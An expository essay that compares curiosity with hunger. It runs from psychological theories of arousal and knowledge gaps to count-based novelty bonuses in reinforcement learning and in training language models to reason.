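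An animal's position on the curve also affects what it seeks. Below the peak, it tends to repeat whatever raises its arousal, and above the peak, whatever lowers it. The same stimulus can therefore attract an under-stimulated animal and repel an over-stimulated one. Hebb used this to explain why people enjoy mild danger and frustration, as in thrillers and bridge problems, but avoid stronger forms of both.

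Berlyne developed a related theory in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*. He agreed with Hebb that animals prefer a moderate amount of stimulation, at the peak of the inverted U, but he thought that too little stimulation raises arousal, as too much does. In his theory, the McGill students were unhappy because monotony had made them tense, while in Hebb's they had too little arousal. Both theories treat curiosity as homeostatic, with a set point for stimulation instead of energy.

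#### Why stimulation never fills anyone up

A set point for stimulation differs from one for food because the body cannot store stimulation. Suppose a person is most comfortable at 10 units of arousal, and arousal halves every hour. Stimulation that adds 5 units every hour keeps bringing arousal back to 10 by replacing the 5 units lost. If the stimulation stops, arousal falls to 5 after one hour and 2.5 after two.

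The drive for stimulation needs a steady supply and cannot be satisfied in advance by one large dose. If the person starts with 80 units, arousal is still at 40 after one hour and 20 after two, so they are over-stimulated. It passes through the optimum at the third hour and has fallen to 5 by the fourth. Someone who has eaten a large dinner can go without food until morning, but an exciting evening does not make it comfortable to stare at a blank wall the next day.

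This does not make the drive insatiable, because the person in the example wants the same 5 units an hour every week. But habituation makes repeated material less stimulating. If a piece of music adds 5 units on the first hearing and only 2 on the tenth, the listener will need different music to stay at the same level. So someone with a fixed appetite for stimulation could keep needing new material for a lifetime.

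#### Testing the set point

The McGill study fits the left-hand side of the curve, where stimulation is too low. A student who asks to hear the same talk a fifteenth time cannot expect to learn much from it, so the study looks like evidence of a hunger for stimulation, whether or not the stimulation carries information.

In 1961, Jones, Wilkinson and Braden published experiments that could separate a desire for information from a desire for light. They kept volunteers in darkness and let them respond for predictable or unpredictable series of coloured light flashes. An unpredictable series carries more information than a predictable one with the same number of flashes, because a viewer can guess less of it in advance. The volunteers responded more for the unpredictable series, although the predictable ones would have served just as well if they had wanted only light. They also responded more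 the longer they had gone without information. Jones and his colleagues concluded that a lack of information can motivate people much as a lack of food does.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The students in Montreal could choose between an old recording and nothing, and they took the recording. The volunteers in the 1961 experiments chose between more and less informative lights. A person can prefer any stimulation to none and still prefer the informative kind, just as a starving person will eat anything but would rather have a proper meal. The desire for stimulation that these experiments measured is also general, since the volunteers in the dark had no question that the red and green flashes would answer. Berlyne called this "diversive" curiosity, which seeks stimulation from any source, as opposed to "specific" curiosity about one thing.

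Neither study is much evidence about the right-hand side of the curve, because both started from severe deprivation and a drive with no upper set point could have produced the same results. Animals' frequent avoidance of novelty is better evidence that they can have too much of it. Sheldon (1969) notes that many field studies, and some laboratory studies, suggest that avoidance is the more common response. Several theorists had reconciled this with the laboratory work on exploration by proposing an optimum level, so that an animal approaches moderate novelty and retreats from strong novelty. The proposal is reasonable, but it can explain almost any result if the experimenter decides where the optimum lies only after seeing whether the animal approached. Fear is also an obvious rival explanation. Butler reports that monkeys refused to open a door when they had just seen a large dog close up,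 which fear can explain without assuming that they had had too much information.

In *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting*, Di Nocera, Finzi and colleagues (2014) describe another weakness of optimal arousal theory, which they take from the psychologist Jordan Litman. If the pleasant state is being interested, then finding the answer ends it. A person who wanted only to stay at the optimum would have a reason not to read the last chapter of a mystery. Most readers do want to know who did it, and explaining that requires a theory of why people want their questions answered.

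### The gap that closes

In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), the American economist and psychologist George Loewenstein describes curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. This deprivation does not depend on how long the person has gone without information. Someone who has never heard of a murder is not curious about who committed it, but becomes curious on learning that it happened and that the police have eight suspects.

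The size of such a gap can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely. Eight equally likely suspects make a gap of 3 bits. A clue that clears four of them removes 1 bit, a second clue that clears two of the remaining four removes another, and a third that leaves only the culprit removes the last. If the reward is the fall in uncertainty, each clue gives a reward of 1 bit and the total is 3, the size of the gap at the start. The sum telescopes as the rewards for eating do, so the total reward from one question is limited, and the question gives no more reward once it is answered.

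People cannot be curious about a gap in their knowledge that they don't notice, so the largest gaps need not be the most interesting. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier test of this by Kang and colleagues, who used 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). Participants rated how confident they were that they knew each answer and how curious they were about it. Curiosity was highest when confidence was moderate, and lower when confidence was high or low. Participants were also more willing to spend time or tokens on the answers they were more curious about. Several other groups have replicated the results.

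This curve is also an inverted U, but its horizontal axis differs from Hebb's. Hebb's axis is the arousal of the whole brain, and an animal to the right of the peak is over-stimulated. For trivia questions, the axis is confidence about one answer, so someone at the right-hand end is calm and has little left to find out. The trivia curve is therefore not evidence of a set point past which information becomes unpleasant.

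Its left-hand side may also depend on the situation. Frede and colleagues discuss a theory by Dubey and Griffiths, in which people are most curious about information they expect to both teach them a lot and be useful later. If familiar things are the most likely to turn up again, people benefit from being curious about what they already partly know. If everything is equally likely to turn up, they benefit from being curious about what they know least, and Dubey and Griffiths found that people's curiosity shifted in that direction.

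Frede and colleagues tested the gap theory directly by showing people the gaps in their own knowledge. In two online experiments, with 501 and 511 participants, everyone took an 18-question test on elephant conservation in Botswana and then chose whether to read or skip each of six short chapters on the subject. One group first saw a bar with their score for the chapter's topic (0, 33, 67 or 100%), while the other saw only the topic. Showing people a moderate gap made them significantly more likely to read the chapter. In the second experiment, where participants knew they would be tested again, it also led to larger gains in their scores. The main analysis of the first experiment left out people who read or skipped every chapter, but including them gave much the same results.

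Frede and colleagues cite ten experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues that come close to directly testing whether curiosity stops when the knowledge gap closes. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then learned only whether they had been right. People who had been confidently wrong became more curious about the correct answer, while those who had been right stopped being curious. A single word of feedback satisfied them completely, whereas satisfying hunger takes a substantial amount of food.

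Unlike hunger, curiosity about a question does not return by itself once the question is answered. Someone who learned the answer to a trivia question yesterday does not want to hear it again today, unless they have forgotten it. Curiosity can also disappear without an answer, whereas hunger is much harder to forget about. Loewenstein lists transience among curiosity's characteristics, along with intensity, a link to impulsive behaviour and a tendency to disappoint when satisfied.

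### Why would anyone want to be curious?

People buy detective novels and start crosswords, which create gaps in their knowledge. This is puzzling if curiosity is a deprivation, because it should then be unpleasant and people should avoid it. Loewenstein himself raised this objection to older theories, which he thought had failed to explain why people seek curiosity out.

A numerical example makes the objection clearer. A reader who has never heard of the murder has no gap. Opening the novel creates a gap of 3 bits, for a reward of −3, and the solution later closes it for a reward of 3, so the total is zero. If the reader discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 and the solution comes one step later, the total is −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3. A reader who wanted only to reduce uncertainty would never open the novel, for the same reason that Keramati and Gutkin's animals do not starve themselves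 to enjoy their next meal more.

Loewenstein replied that satisfying curiosity is itself pleasant, and that the expected pleasure can make up for the discomfort of not knowing. In the example, suppose a good solution gives 1 unit of pleasure on top of the relief. The novel is now worth −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, so the reader has a reason to buy it. This is plausible, but it makes curiosity less like a simple homeostatic drive. The extra pleasure works like the tastiness of food in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and it removes the limit on total reward in the same way.

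Litman responded by distinguishing two kinds of curiosity. Di Nocera and colleagues explain that curiosity can involve wanting an answer, liking the prospect of finding it, or both. Someone waiting to hear whether they have lost their job may badly want to know without expecting to enjoy finding out. Someone leafing through a book about deep-sea fish likes learning about them but would not mind much if the book went missing. Litman called this calmer kind "interest" and used "deprivation" for cases where people both strongly want the answer and expect to enjoy finding it. The gap theory describes deprivation better than interest, because a person can be interested without first feeling uncomfortable.

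People also prefer to leave some gaps in their knowledge open. Frede and colleagues mention that many people choose not to learn their HIV status, even when finding out would cost them nothing. *The demand for and avoidance of information* develops a theory of when people seek or avoid information, and five experiments support three of its predictions. This kind of avoidance is not satiation, because the person has not received any information about their HIV status.

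#### Curiosity at the risk of a shock

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks* (2020), Johnny Lau, Kou Murayama and colleagues compared curiosity directly with hunger. Participants watched magic tricks, read trivia questions or looked at pictures of food, and rated how curious they were about the solution or how much they wanted the food. They then saw a lottery with its odds and chose whether to accept it. If they accepted, they could expect to learn the secret or get the food if they won, and to receive an electric shock if they lost.

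Participants accepted the gamble more often when they were more curious or wanted the food more, and less often when a shock was more likely. In brain scans, accepting the gamble was associated with activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, for both curiosity and food. Participants risked a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, although it had no practical value to them. Rats took a similar risk in experiments that Butler reviews, crossing an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar area with many compartments and no food.

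These results show that curiosity can compete with pain, as hunger can, and that both involve some of the same brain mechanisms. But shared mechanisms for wanting don't imply that curiosity satiates as hunger does. Lau and colleagues measured how much people wanted one answer before they got it. To test for satiation, they would have had to measure whether people wanted a tenth answer less than the first.

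### When answers open questions

Murayama has since argued that knowledge can increase the desire for more of it, whereas eating reduces hunger. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (2022) describes a loop in which a person notices a gap in their knowledge, looks for the answer and is rewarded by finding it. They come to expect that looking for answers will be rewarding, so they are readier to do it again. The new knowledge also lets them see gaps they could not have seen before. Someone who learns that octopuses have three hearts, for example, may wonder what the other two are for. In this way, a passing curiosity can grow into an interest that lasts for years.

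The loop depends on k, the number of new questions an average answer opens. Someone who starts with one question and answers n questions has 1 + n(k − 1) left, as long as they don't run out first.

| New questions per answer (k) | Open questions after 1 answer | Open questions after 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None left after the first |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 |

If an answer raises no new questions (k = 0), curiosity ends after one answer, as the gap theory describes. If each answer raises one new question (k = 1), the person always has exactly one open question. When k is above 1, the number of open questions grows as the person learns. Loewenstein and Murayama can both be right, because answering a question satisfies curiosity about that question even when the person's curiosity as a whole continues.

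Having more open questions does not necessarily make people more curious. They can think about only a few things at once, and a question they forget stops bothering them. Curiosity may be "without bound" in two of the three senses, with no limit on total learning and no natural end to the search, while its strength at any moment stays limited.

The inverted U for trivia questions gives the loop some indirect support. If people who know nothing about a topic are not very curious about it, a little knowledge should make them more curious, as Murayama expects. Their curiosity falls again once they know nearly everything. This is bound to happen with an 18-question quiz on elephant conservation, but may never happen with a subject as large as elephants or mathematics. Whether curiosity feeds itself therefore probably depends on whether the subject can be exhausted, as well as on the person.

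There is less direct evidence. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes a study of information-seeking during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the psychologist Daphna Shohamy and her co-authors concluded that a hunger for specific information can lead to a wider motivation to seek information. Curiosity about one subject would then spread to others, whereas it would be surprising if a craving for salt made people want sugar. However, the researchers point out that people who worried about Covid-19 may have differed from others in other ways that could explain the result. The result also does not quite match Murayama's loop, in which new curiosity comes from answers rather than worry. A firm test would have to randomly assign people to receive answers or not, then follow both groups long enough to see whose curiosity grew.

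### Homeostatic and heterostatic motivation

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who build robots that learn by exploring, distinguished homeostatic from heterostatic motivation. Homeostatic motivation, such as hunger or thirst, pushes an organism to keep some variable near a set point. Heterostatic motivation has no set point and pushes the organism away from its habitual state. A homeostatic agent can stay where it is once its needs are met, but a heterostatic agent will keep moving on as each new place becomes familiar.

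Di Nocera and colleagues designed a simulated robot that has to find food and water while avoiding danger, and that also earns a reward for novelty. They had wanted to include deprivation, as Litman describes it, but found it hard to define for such simple behaviours. Instead, they tied the robot's need to explore to its spare energy, so it explores more when it has plenty. The curious robot learned faster, chose safer actions and gained more energy than a version without curiosity. In animals the relation may be the opposite. After about twenty studies on rats with inconsistent results, Butler thought that food or water deprivation probably increases curiosity, which would make sense if exploring is a way to find something to eat.

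Behaviour alone does not always reveal which kind of motivation an animal has. A person with a strict set point for stimulation still has to keep finding new things, because the old ones stop being stimulating. An observer who recorded only which books they read would mistake them for a heterostatic agent, moving on from everything it knows. But too much novelty should send a person with a set point back to something familiar, whereas a purely heterostatic agent would carry on. Frede and colleagues cite evidence that people choose familiarity over novelty in stressful situations. That favours a set point, although stress may be a competing drive that is stronger than curiosity at the time.

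The five marks of an appetite give different results for one stimulus, for one question and for information in general.

| Mark | One stimulus | One question | Information in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with deprivation | Interest recovers, but there is little sign that it climbs above its starting level | No: it rises when the person notices the gap, not with time since the last answer | Yes, over hours of isolation |
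| Falls with consumption | Yes, often within minutes | Yes, when the answer arrives | Uncertain: responding for light falls, but answers may raise curiosity |
| Recovers after a pause | Probably, at least in part | Not unless the person forgets the answer | Yes, in that monotony brings it back |
| Falls most for the thing just consumed | Yes: a new object revives exploration | Yes: other questions stay open | Not applicable, since it covers every source |
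| Has a set point past which more is unwelcome | No: interest merely fades | It has an end point, but nothing shows that going past it is unpleasant | Likely for stimulation, unproven for information |

Some of the evidence for recovery in the first column comes from rats in mazes. Butler notes that they usually enter the part they visited least recently, as expected if their interest in a place recovers while they are away from it.

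The evidence in the last column is the weakest. Researchers have shown many times that people and monkeys want stimulation more after going without it. But they have seldom let people have as much information as they want and measured when they stop, as Rolls and colleagues did with cheese and sausages. The experiment would be difficult because the material would have to stay new and interesting for days, and everyone would eventually stop reading anyway from tiredness or hunger.

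## Do count-based novelty bonuses run out, and can they recover?

It is hard to test when people have had enough new information, but for an artificial agent we can work out part of the answer from the formula its designer chose for the novelty bonus. The best-understood formulas use a count of the agent's previous visits to a state, and the bonus shrinks as the count grows.

### Where the formula comes from

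A gambler faces a row of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. If a machine paid nothing on its first two pulls, it may have a low average payout, or the gambler may have been unlucky. One sensible strategy is to estimate a range that probably contains each machine's true average, then pull the machine whose range has the highest upper end. The gambler will then choose a machine either because it pays well or because its average is still very uncertain.

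For payouts between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, the range extends 0.43 on either side of the observed average after 10 pulls, and 0.043 after 1,000. A hundred times as many pulls make the range ten times narrower, because uncertainty about an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to agents that move between states. When their agent plans, it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

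bonus = β/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and β is a constant. Many later methods count visits to a state and ignore the action, and the sums below do the same.

Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, an agent using this bonus acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Those exceptions can come at any time, because the agent may take very long to reach some part of its world. The theory doesn't require the agent to know when it has found a good policy, so it contains nothing like a feeling of fullness. The bonus becomes too small to change what the agent does.

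*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus that shrinks faster than a constant divided by n loses the guarantee, because the agent then explores too little. But designers do want the bonus to disappear eventually. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends rewards that "naturally fade to zero" once the agent understands its surroundings.

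### Counting states that never repeat

Counting works in a small maze but not in a video game, where the same arrangement of pixels hardly ever appears twice. Almost every screen would have a count of zero, so the agent would treat all of them as equally new.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this with pseudo-counts. They use a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after learning from one more sighting. If these were ordinary frequencies, they would be

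ρ = N/M and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1)

where N is the number of sightings of this screen and M the number of sightings of all screens. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of a screen raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, as if the screen had already appeared nearly 200 times. That exact screen may never have appeared before, but the model has been trained on many similar ones.

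Bellemare and colleagues then gave their agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. They tried this on five Atari games that are hard to explore, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must get through rooms full of traps and seldom scores. Most earlier agents had average scores close to zero and never saw most of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the bonus, the agent reliably got through 15 of them within 50 million frames.

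Random network distillation, introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues in 2018, doesn't need a density model. It gives the agent two extra neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, so it always turns a given screen into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is high for new states and falls as the second network learns (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee about how this kind of bonus should decay. The sums that follow are exact only for real counts.

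### Adding it up

When β is 1, an agent that keeps returning to one state receives a bonus of 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. The table compares the total with the totals for two bonuses that shrink faster.

| Visits | Total with 1/√n | Total with 1/n | Total if the bonus shrinks by a tenth each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 5.2 | Just under 10 |
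| 10,000 | 198.5 | 9.8 | Just under 10 |
| No end | No limit | No limit | Never passes 10 |

All three bonuses fade towards zero, but only the last has a limited total. The second bonus's total passes 10 on visit 12,367 and keeps growing, ever more slowly. A reward can therefore fade permanently and still add up to any amount if the agent runs long enough.

Most worlds have more than one state. After n visits to a state, the total from it is at most 2√n. If there are S states and the agent takes T steps, the overall total is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, with T/S visits to each state. This gives

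total ≤ S × 2√(T/S) = 2√(ST)

and dividing by T gives an average of at most 2√(S/T) per step. In a world of 100 states, an agent that spreads out 10,000 steps evenly earns about 1,859, or 0.19 per step. After a million steps it has earned about 19,854, but its average is down to 0.02. The total has no limit, while the average goes to zero.

The average bonus matters more for behaviour. After a million steps spread evenly across the 100-state world, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has discounted future bonuses totalling less than 1, compared with 100 for an agent that earns a constant 1 per step. If a state also offers a task reward of 0.05 per step, that reward matches the state's bonus at the 400th visit and exceeds it afterwards. The bonus never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below almost any other reward.

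A count-based bonus runs out only if the number of states is finite and the counts keep rising. An agent that can always find a new state can always earn the full bonus. Strehl and Littman capped their counts at a number, m, to make the proof manageable. With m at 100, the bonus would never fall below 0.1, and the bonuses from 10,000 visits would add up to about 1,009 instead of 198.5. In their experiments, a very large or infinite m worked better.

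### Satiation, habituation or a supply running out?

The standard bonus has two of the five marks of an appetite: it falls with exposure, and it falls most for the state the agent has just visited. A new state still gets the full bonus, however often the agent has visited others. Pseudo-counts are a little less specific because similar screens share some of their count, much as eating one savoury food makes other savoury foods less appealing.

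Neither deprivation nor a pause raises the bonus. A state with 100 visits offers 0.1 however long the agent stays away. Bellemare and colleagues happened to run something close to a recovery test in the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked the chicken up the screen for another 250,000, then repeated both phases. They tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. A habituated animal would have begun to recover its interest during the second wait, when the chicken never crossed. The pseudo-count instead rose slightly, because crossing and waiting look partly alike on the screen, so a bonus based on it would have kept falling.

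The standard bonus also has no set point. It never goes below zero, so it never penalizes a visit, and it doesn't shrink when novelty is too high. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) contrasts people, whose interest peaks at moderate novelty, with many artificial bonuses, which keep growing as novelty increases.

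"Habituation" is therefore the wrong word, since recovery is part of its definition. "Satiation" is closer because consumption causes the fall, but satiation is a change in the consumer. Someone who has eaten a large dinner is less interested in food generally, even if they have some room for dessert. The agent responds as strongly to a new state after a million steps as it did at the start, and only the bonuses for states it has already visited have shrunk.

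The agent is best described as using up a supply of novelty, like a miner who works through one seam after another and is as keen as ever on gold. With a bonus of 1/√n, the supply never quite runs out, but each repeat visit yields less. The agent does change in one sense, because its memory stores the counts. But its appetite for novelty hasn't weakened, since it still responds with full interest when offered something new.

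### Counts that do recover

Not every bonus based on counts fades for good. The best-known strategy for slot machines, called the upper confidence bound, adds a different bonus to each machine's average payout. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives it as

bonus = √(2 log t/n)

where t is the number of pulls on all the machines together and n the number on this one. If the gambler leaves a machine alone, n stays the same while t grows, so the bonus rises. For a machine with four pulls, it is 1.5 when t is 100 and 2.1 when t is 10,000. Eventually it is high enough for the gambler to try the machine again, which brings it down.

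This cycle looks much more like hunger, except that the intervals keep getting longer. If there are two machines and one pays 0.5 less on average, the gambler will try the worse one about 62 times in the first 10,000 pulls and only about 46 times in the next 990,000. A designer can also remove the cycle. *Ballad* (2026), which uses such a bonus to choose between language models on a fixed budget, replaces t with the planned total number of rounds. The bonus for a model that isn't chosen then stays constant "rather than growing unboundedly with elapsed time".

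Novelty can also recover if it depends on a state's share of all visits instead of the number. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), define novelty as minus the logarithm of this share, with a small correction for states the agent has never seen. In a world of 100 states, every state starts with a novelty of 4.6. A state that has had 100 of the agent's 10,000 visits is still at 4.6. If the agent then stays away for 90,000 steps, the state's share falls to a tenth and its novelty rises to 6.9.

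That is higher than where it started, which the minimal model of habituation cannot produce. The agent also resembles Butler's monkeys, which opened the door of their box more often the longer they had been shut in. If the agent is confined to one state for 100 steps, the novelty of any unvisited state rises to about 9.2, and after 10,000 steps it is about 13.8.

This bonus never runs out. If the agent divides its time equally between the 100 states, it earns 4.6 per step for as long as it runs. An agent whose reward for an old state can recover has an advantage when the world changes. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six internal rewards in many kinds of maze, and in one test they added an unannounced prize after 2,000 steps. The novelty-seekers were best at finding it because they had kept visiting every part of the maze. Agents rewarded for information gain were by then receiving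 almost no reward and drifting towards random movement.

### Abandoned frontiers

An agent whose novelty bonus fades permanently can abandon a place before fully exploring it. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues called this "detachment" in their 2021 *Nature* paper on the exploration algorithm Go-Explore.

An agent might start each episode between two long corridors. Over many episodes it explores the first ten rooms of the left corridor, until they give little bonus. It then steps by chance into the right corridor, where every room is new, and spends its next thousand episodes there. When it has used up the bonuses in the right corridor, it has no incentive to return to the left one. The eleventh room on the left would give the full bonus, but the agent has never seen it, and the ten rooms on the way give almost none.

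This is consistent with Strehl and Littman's guarantee, because detachment comes from a bonus that fades permanently combined with an unreliable memory. Their agent keeps a complete table of what it has tried and assumes that anything untried is excellent. When it plans, the assumed value of the eleventh room carries back along the corridor, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it by only about 10% over ten steps. A neural network that learns mostly from recent experience has no such table, so by the time it has finished with the right corridor, it may have forgotten how to get through the left one.

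Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and a way back to each. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and then starts to explore. It averaged over 40,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the best earlier agents had managed roughly 11,000. This is only indirect evidence that detachment was the main problem. The main version of Go-Explore could also reload a saved position in the game instead of repeating a dangerous journey, which would have helped even if detachment was not the main problem.

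### A memory wiped every episode

*Never Give Up*, by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, repairs the fading in a different way. It combines a memory that lasts for one episode with one that lasts for the agent's whole life:

bonus = e × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here e is the episodic bonus, roughly 1/√n, where n counts only visits in the current episode. The agent estimates n by comparing its present situation with those stored since the episode began, and it clears the store when the episode ends. The other factor, α, measures lifetime novelty by random network distillation and is above 1 when the prediction error is higher than usual.

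Suppose a room is so unfamiliar that its lifetime-novelty factor, α, is 3. The first visit in an episode earns 3, and the fourth earns 1.5. After many episodes the room is familiar and α has dropped to 1 or below, but the formula keeps the factor from falling under 1, so the first visit in each new episode still earns 1. The extra reward for lifetime novelty fades over training, while the episodic reward returns in full each episode. Meng and Cui's description of *Never Give Up* as decaying its internal rewards over training is therefore true only of the lifetime-novelty part.

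If the agent visits 50 different rooms once each per episode, the episodic part of the bonus alone totals 50 per episode and 500,000 over 10,000 episodes. A lifetime bonus of 1/√n for the same rooms would total about 9,900.

In the corridor example, the ten used-up rooms become worth visiting again at the start of the next episode, so the agent has a reason to walk back through them and may come across the eleventh. Game scores, though now only of historical interest, give some support to the idea that this helps. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that Burda and colleagues trained with a lifetime bonus averaged 8,152 points in 2018, and *Never Give Up* averaged about 10,400 in 2020, though a few other agents had already scored slightly higher than *Never Give Up*. *Pitfall!* is stronger evidence, because *Never Give Up* averaged 8,400 on it, while earlier agents without human demonstrations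 or hand-made features had not scored above zero.

The episodic bonus recovers, so it is closer to an appetite than the lifetime bonus is. But hunger builds up gradually as the body uses energy, while the episodic bonus returns all at once when an episode ends, and by the same amount whether the episode lasted ten seconds or an hour.

### Letting the agent see its counts

A fading bonus also makes learning harder. An agent might earn 1 the first time it enters a room and 0.1 the hundredth time, although the room looks the same. If the agent's input shows only the room, the reward appears to change for no reason, and the agent can at best learn some average of the amounts.

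In 2023, Roger Creus Castanyer, Joshua Romoff and Glen Berseth proposed adding the counts, or whatever other quantities determine the bonus, to the agent's input, so that the bonus becomes a fixed function of what the agent can observe. An agent that sees how often it has visited a room can learn that the room is worth 1 before the first visit and 0.1 after 100 visits. They reported better exploration in several kinds of environment, including three-dimensional navigation tasks and environments whose layout changes each time.

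Hunger gives animals the same sort of information. Food is worth less as the deficit shrinks, so an animal that couldn't sense its deficit would find the same food very rewarding at some times and nearly worthless at others, with no way to predict which. Because real animals can feel how hungry they are, they can learn one rule that predicts the food's value in every case. The agent in *Never Give Up* has a weaker version of this sense, because its inputs include its latest bonus.

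Including visit counts in an agent's observations could also change its behaviour after training. An agent with frozen weights normally cannot tell that it has opened the same door fifty times. If it observes its counts and somebody keeps them up to date, its interest in familiar things can keep fading with exposure, as the bonus did, even though it has stopped learning. However, because the counts only go up, they can indicate growing satiation but not a recovering appetite.

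### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, several groups have used novelty bonuses to train large language models to reason. In the usual method, the model writes a batch of attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. This raises accuracy but makes the attempts more and more alike.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that the loss of variety spreads from problems the model has solved to those it hasn't. After long training, the model had solved fewer of its training problems than the untrained version would have with the same number of attempts. A bonus for new reasoning is hard to define because the same argument can be worded in countless ways, so the researchers counted final answers instead. An exact count was feasible because the models they studied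 gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average.

Their first bonus is the standard 1/√n, where n is how many times the model has given that answer to that problem during training. The bonus shrinks with each repetition and never recovers. With it, the model solved more of its training problems but did not do consistently better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspected that the model was wasting effort on wrong answers. Estimating a slot machine's average payout takes many pulls because payouts vary, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time, so trying it once should be enough.

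They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive amount on its first three appearances, nothing on the fourth and a negative amount after that. The running total peaks at 0.78 and falls to about −31 after 100 appearances. On paper, unlike the standard bonus, this one has a point past which repeating an answer is penalized. Subtracting the constant improved results on new problems.

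The resemblance to an overfull diner is limited, though. As Song and colleagues note, subtracting the same constant from every answer's reward does not change the average direction of training, which depends on how the rewards compare. The model also has to give some answer. A full diner can stop eating, but a model that has used up every answer will still produce whichever one is penalized least. And because the count never falls, the penalty on an answer does not fade with time.

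Their last method has no long-term memory. It penalises each attempt according to how many others in the current batch gave the same answer. In a batch of eight, if three attempts give the same answer, each receives a penalty of 0.25. The penalty never fades, because every batch starts afresh, as every episode does in *Never Give Up*.

During training, the models with the lifetime bonus solved more problems and found a greater number of different answers. But on problems the model had not solved, a batch of eight contained an average of 4.86 different answers with the lifetime bonus, 4.81 without any bonus, and 5.39 with the batch penalty. Song and colleagues note that the batch penalty could also fail, because a model that gave the same eight wrong answers in every batch would never be penalised if those eight all differed from each other. They suggest that the two methods may complement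 each other, which was also the reasoning behind *Never Give Up*.

#### When the designer undoes the fading

Zhang and colleagues count how often whole chains of reasoning occur, using a neural network trained to predict coin flips. Each time a piece of text turns up, the training program flips a new set of coins, scored +1 or −1. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips made so far for that text. After one occurrence the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n occurrences the square is about 1/n, because the flips partly cancel out. The network gives similar outputs for similar texts, so it can also estimate a count for a text that hasn't appeared before.

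The raw bonus therefore declines over training, as Zhang and colleagues observe. But they reward each attempt according to how far its bonus is above or below the average for attempts at the same problem, measured in standard deviations. If four attempts have raw bonuses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first scores 1.73. It still scores 1.73 if the raw bonuses later fall to 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The conversion removes the fading completely because it scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group.

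The researchers restore some fading with a schedule that raises the weight on the bonus for the first 10 training steps, then gradually lowers it to a tenth of its maximum by step 200. Two of their mathematics runs ended before step 200. The one using the simpler of their two training methods stopped at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its maximum. They also limit the bonus so that it raises the credit for a correct attempt by at most half and never turns the penalty for a wrong attempt into a reward.

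The gains in that run were modest. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60% on one set of competition problems, but that set has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more solved. The average over six sets rose from 65.8% to 67.4%. Zhang and colleagues also filter out repetition, needless computer code and rare characters, which could otherwise count as novel. Without that filter, the average fell to 63.8%, lower than with no bonus.

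Other methods differ mainly in how they decide that two pieces of reasoning are the same.

- *CDE* (2025) tried sorting chains of reasoning into cells and counting how many landed in each. This failed because the sorting could not tell different kinds of reasoning apart. A new idea could land in a crowded cell and get almost no bonus, which is fading without exposure.
- *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal activity to measure how unlike earlier answers a new one is. A bonus of this type shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the model keeps producing answers that look alike internally, so it behaves much like a count.
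- *ExTra* (2026) measures the distance between numerical summaries of the sentences. A distance has no count in it, so it fades only if the answers used for comparison accumulate.

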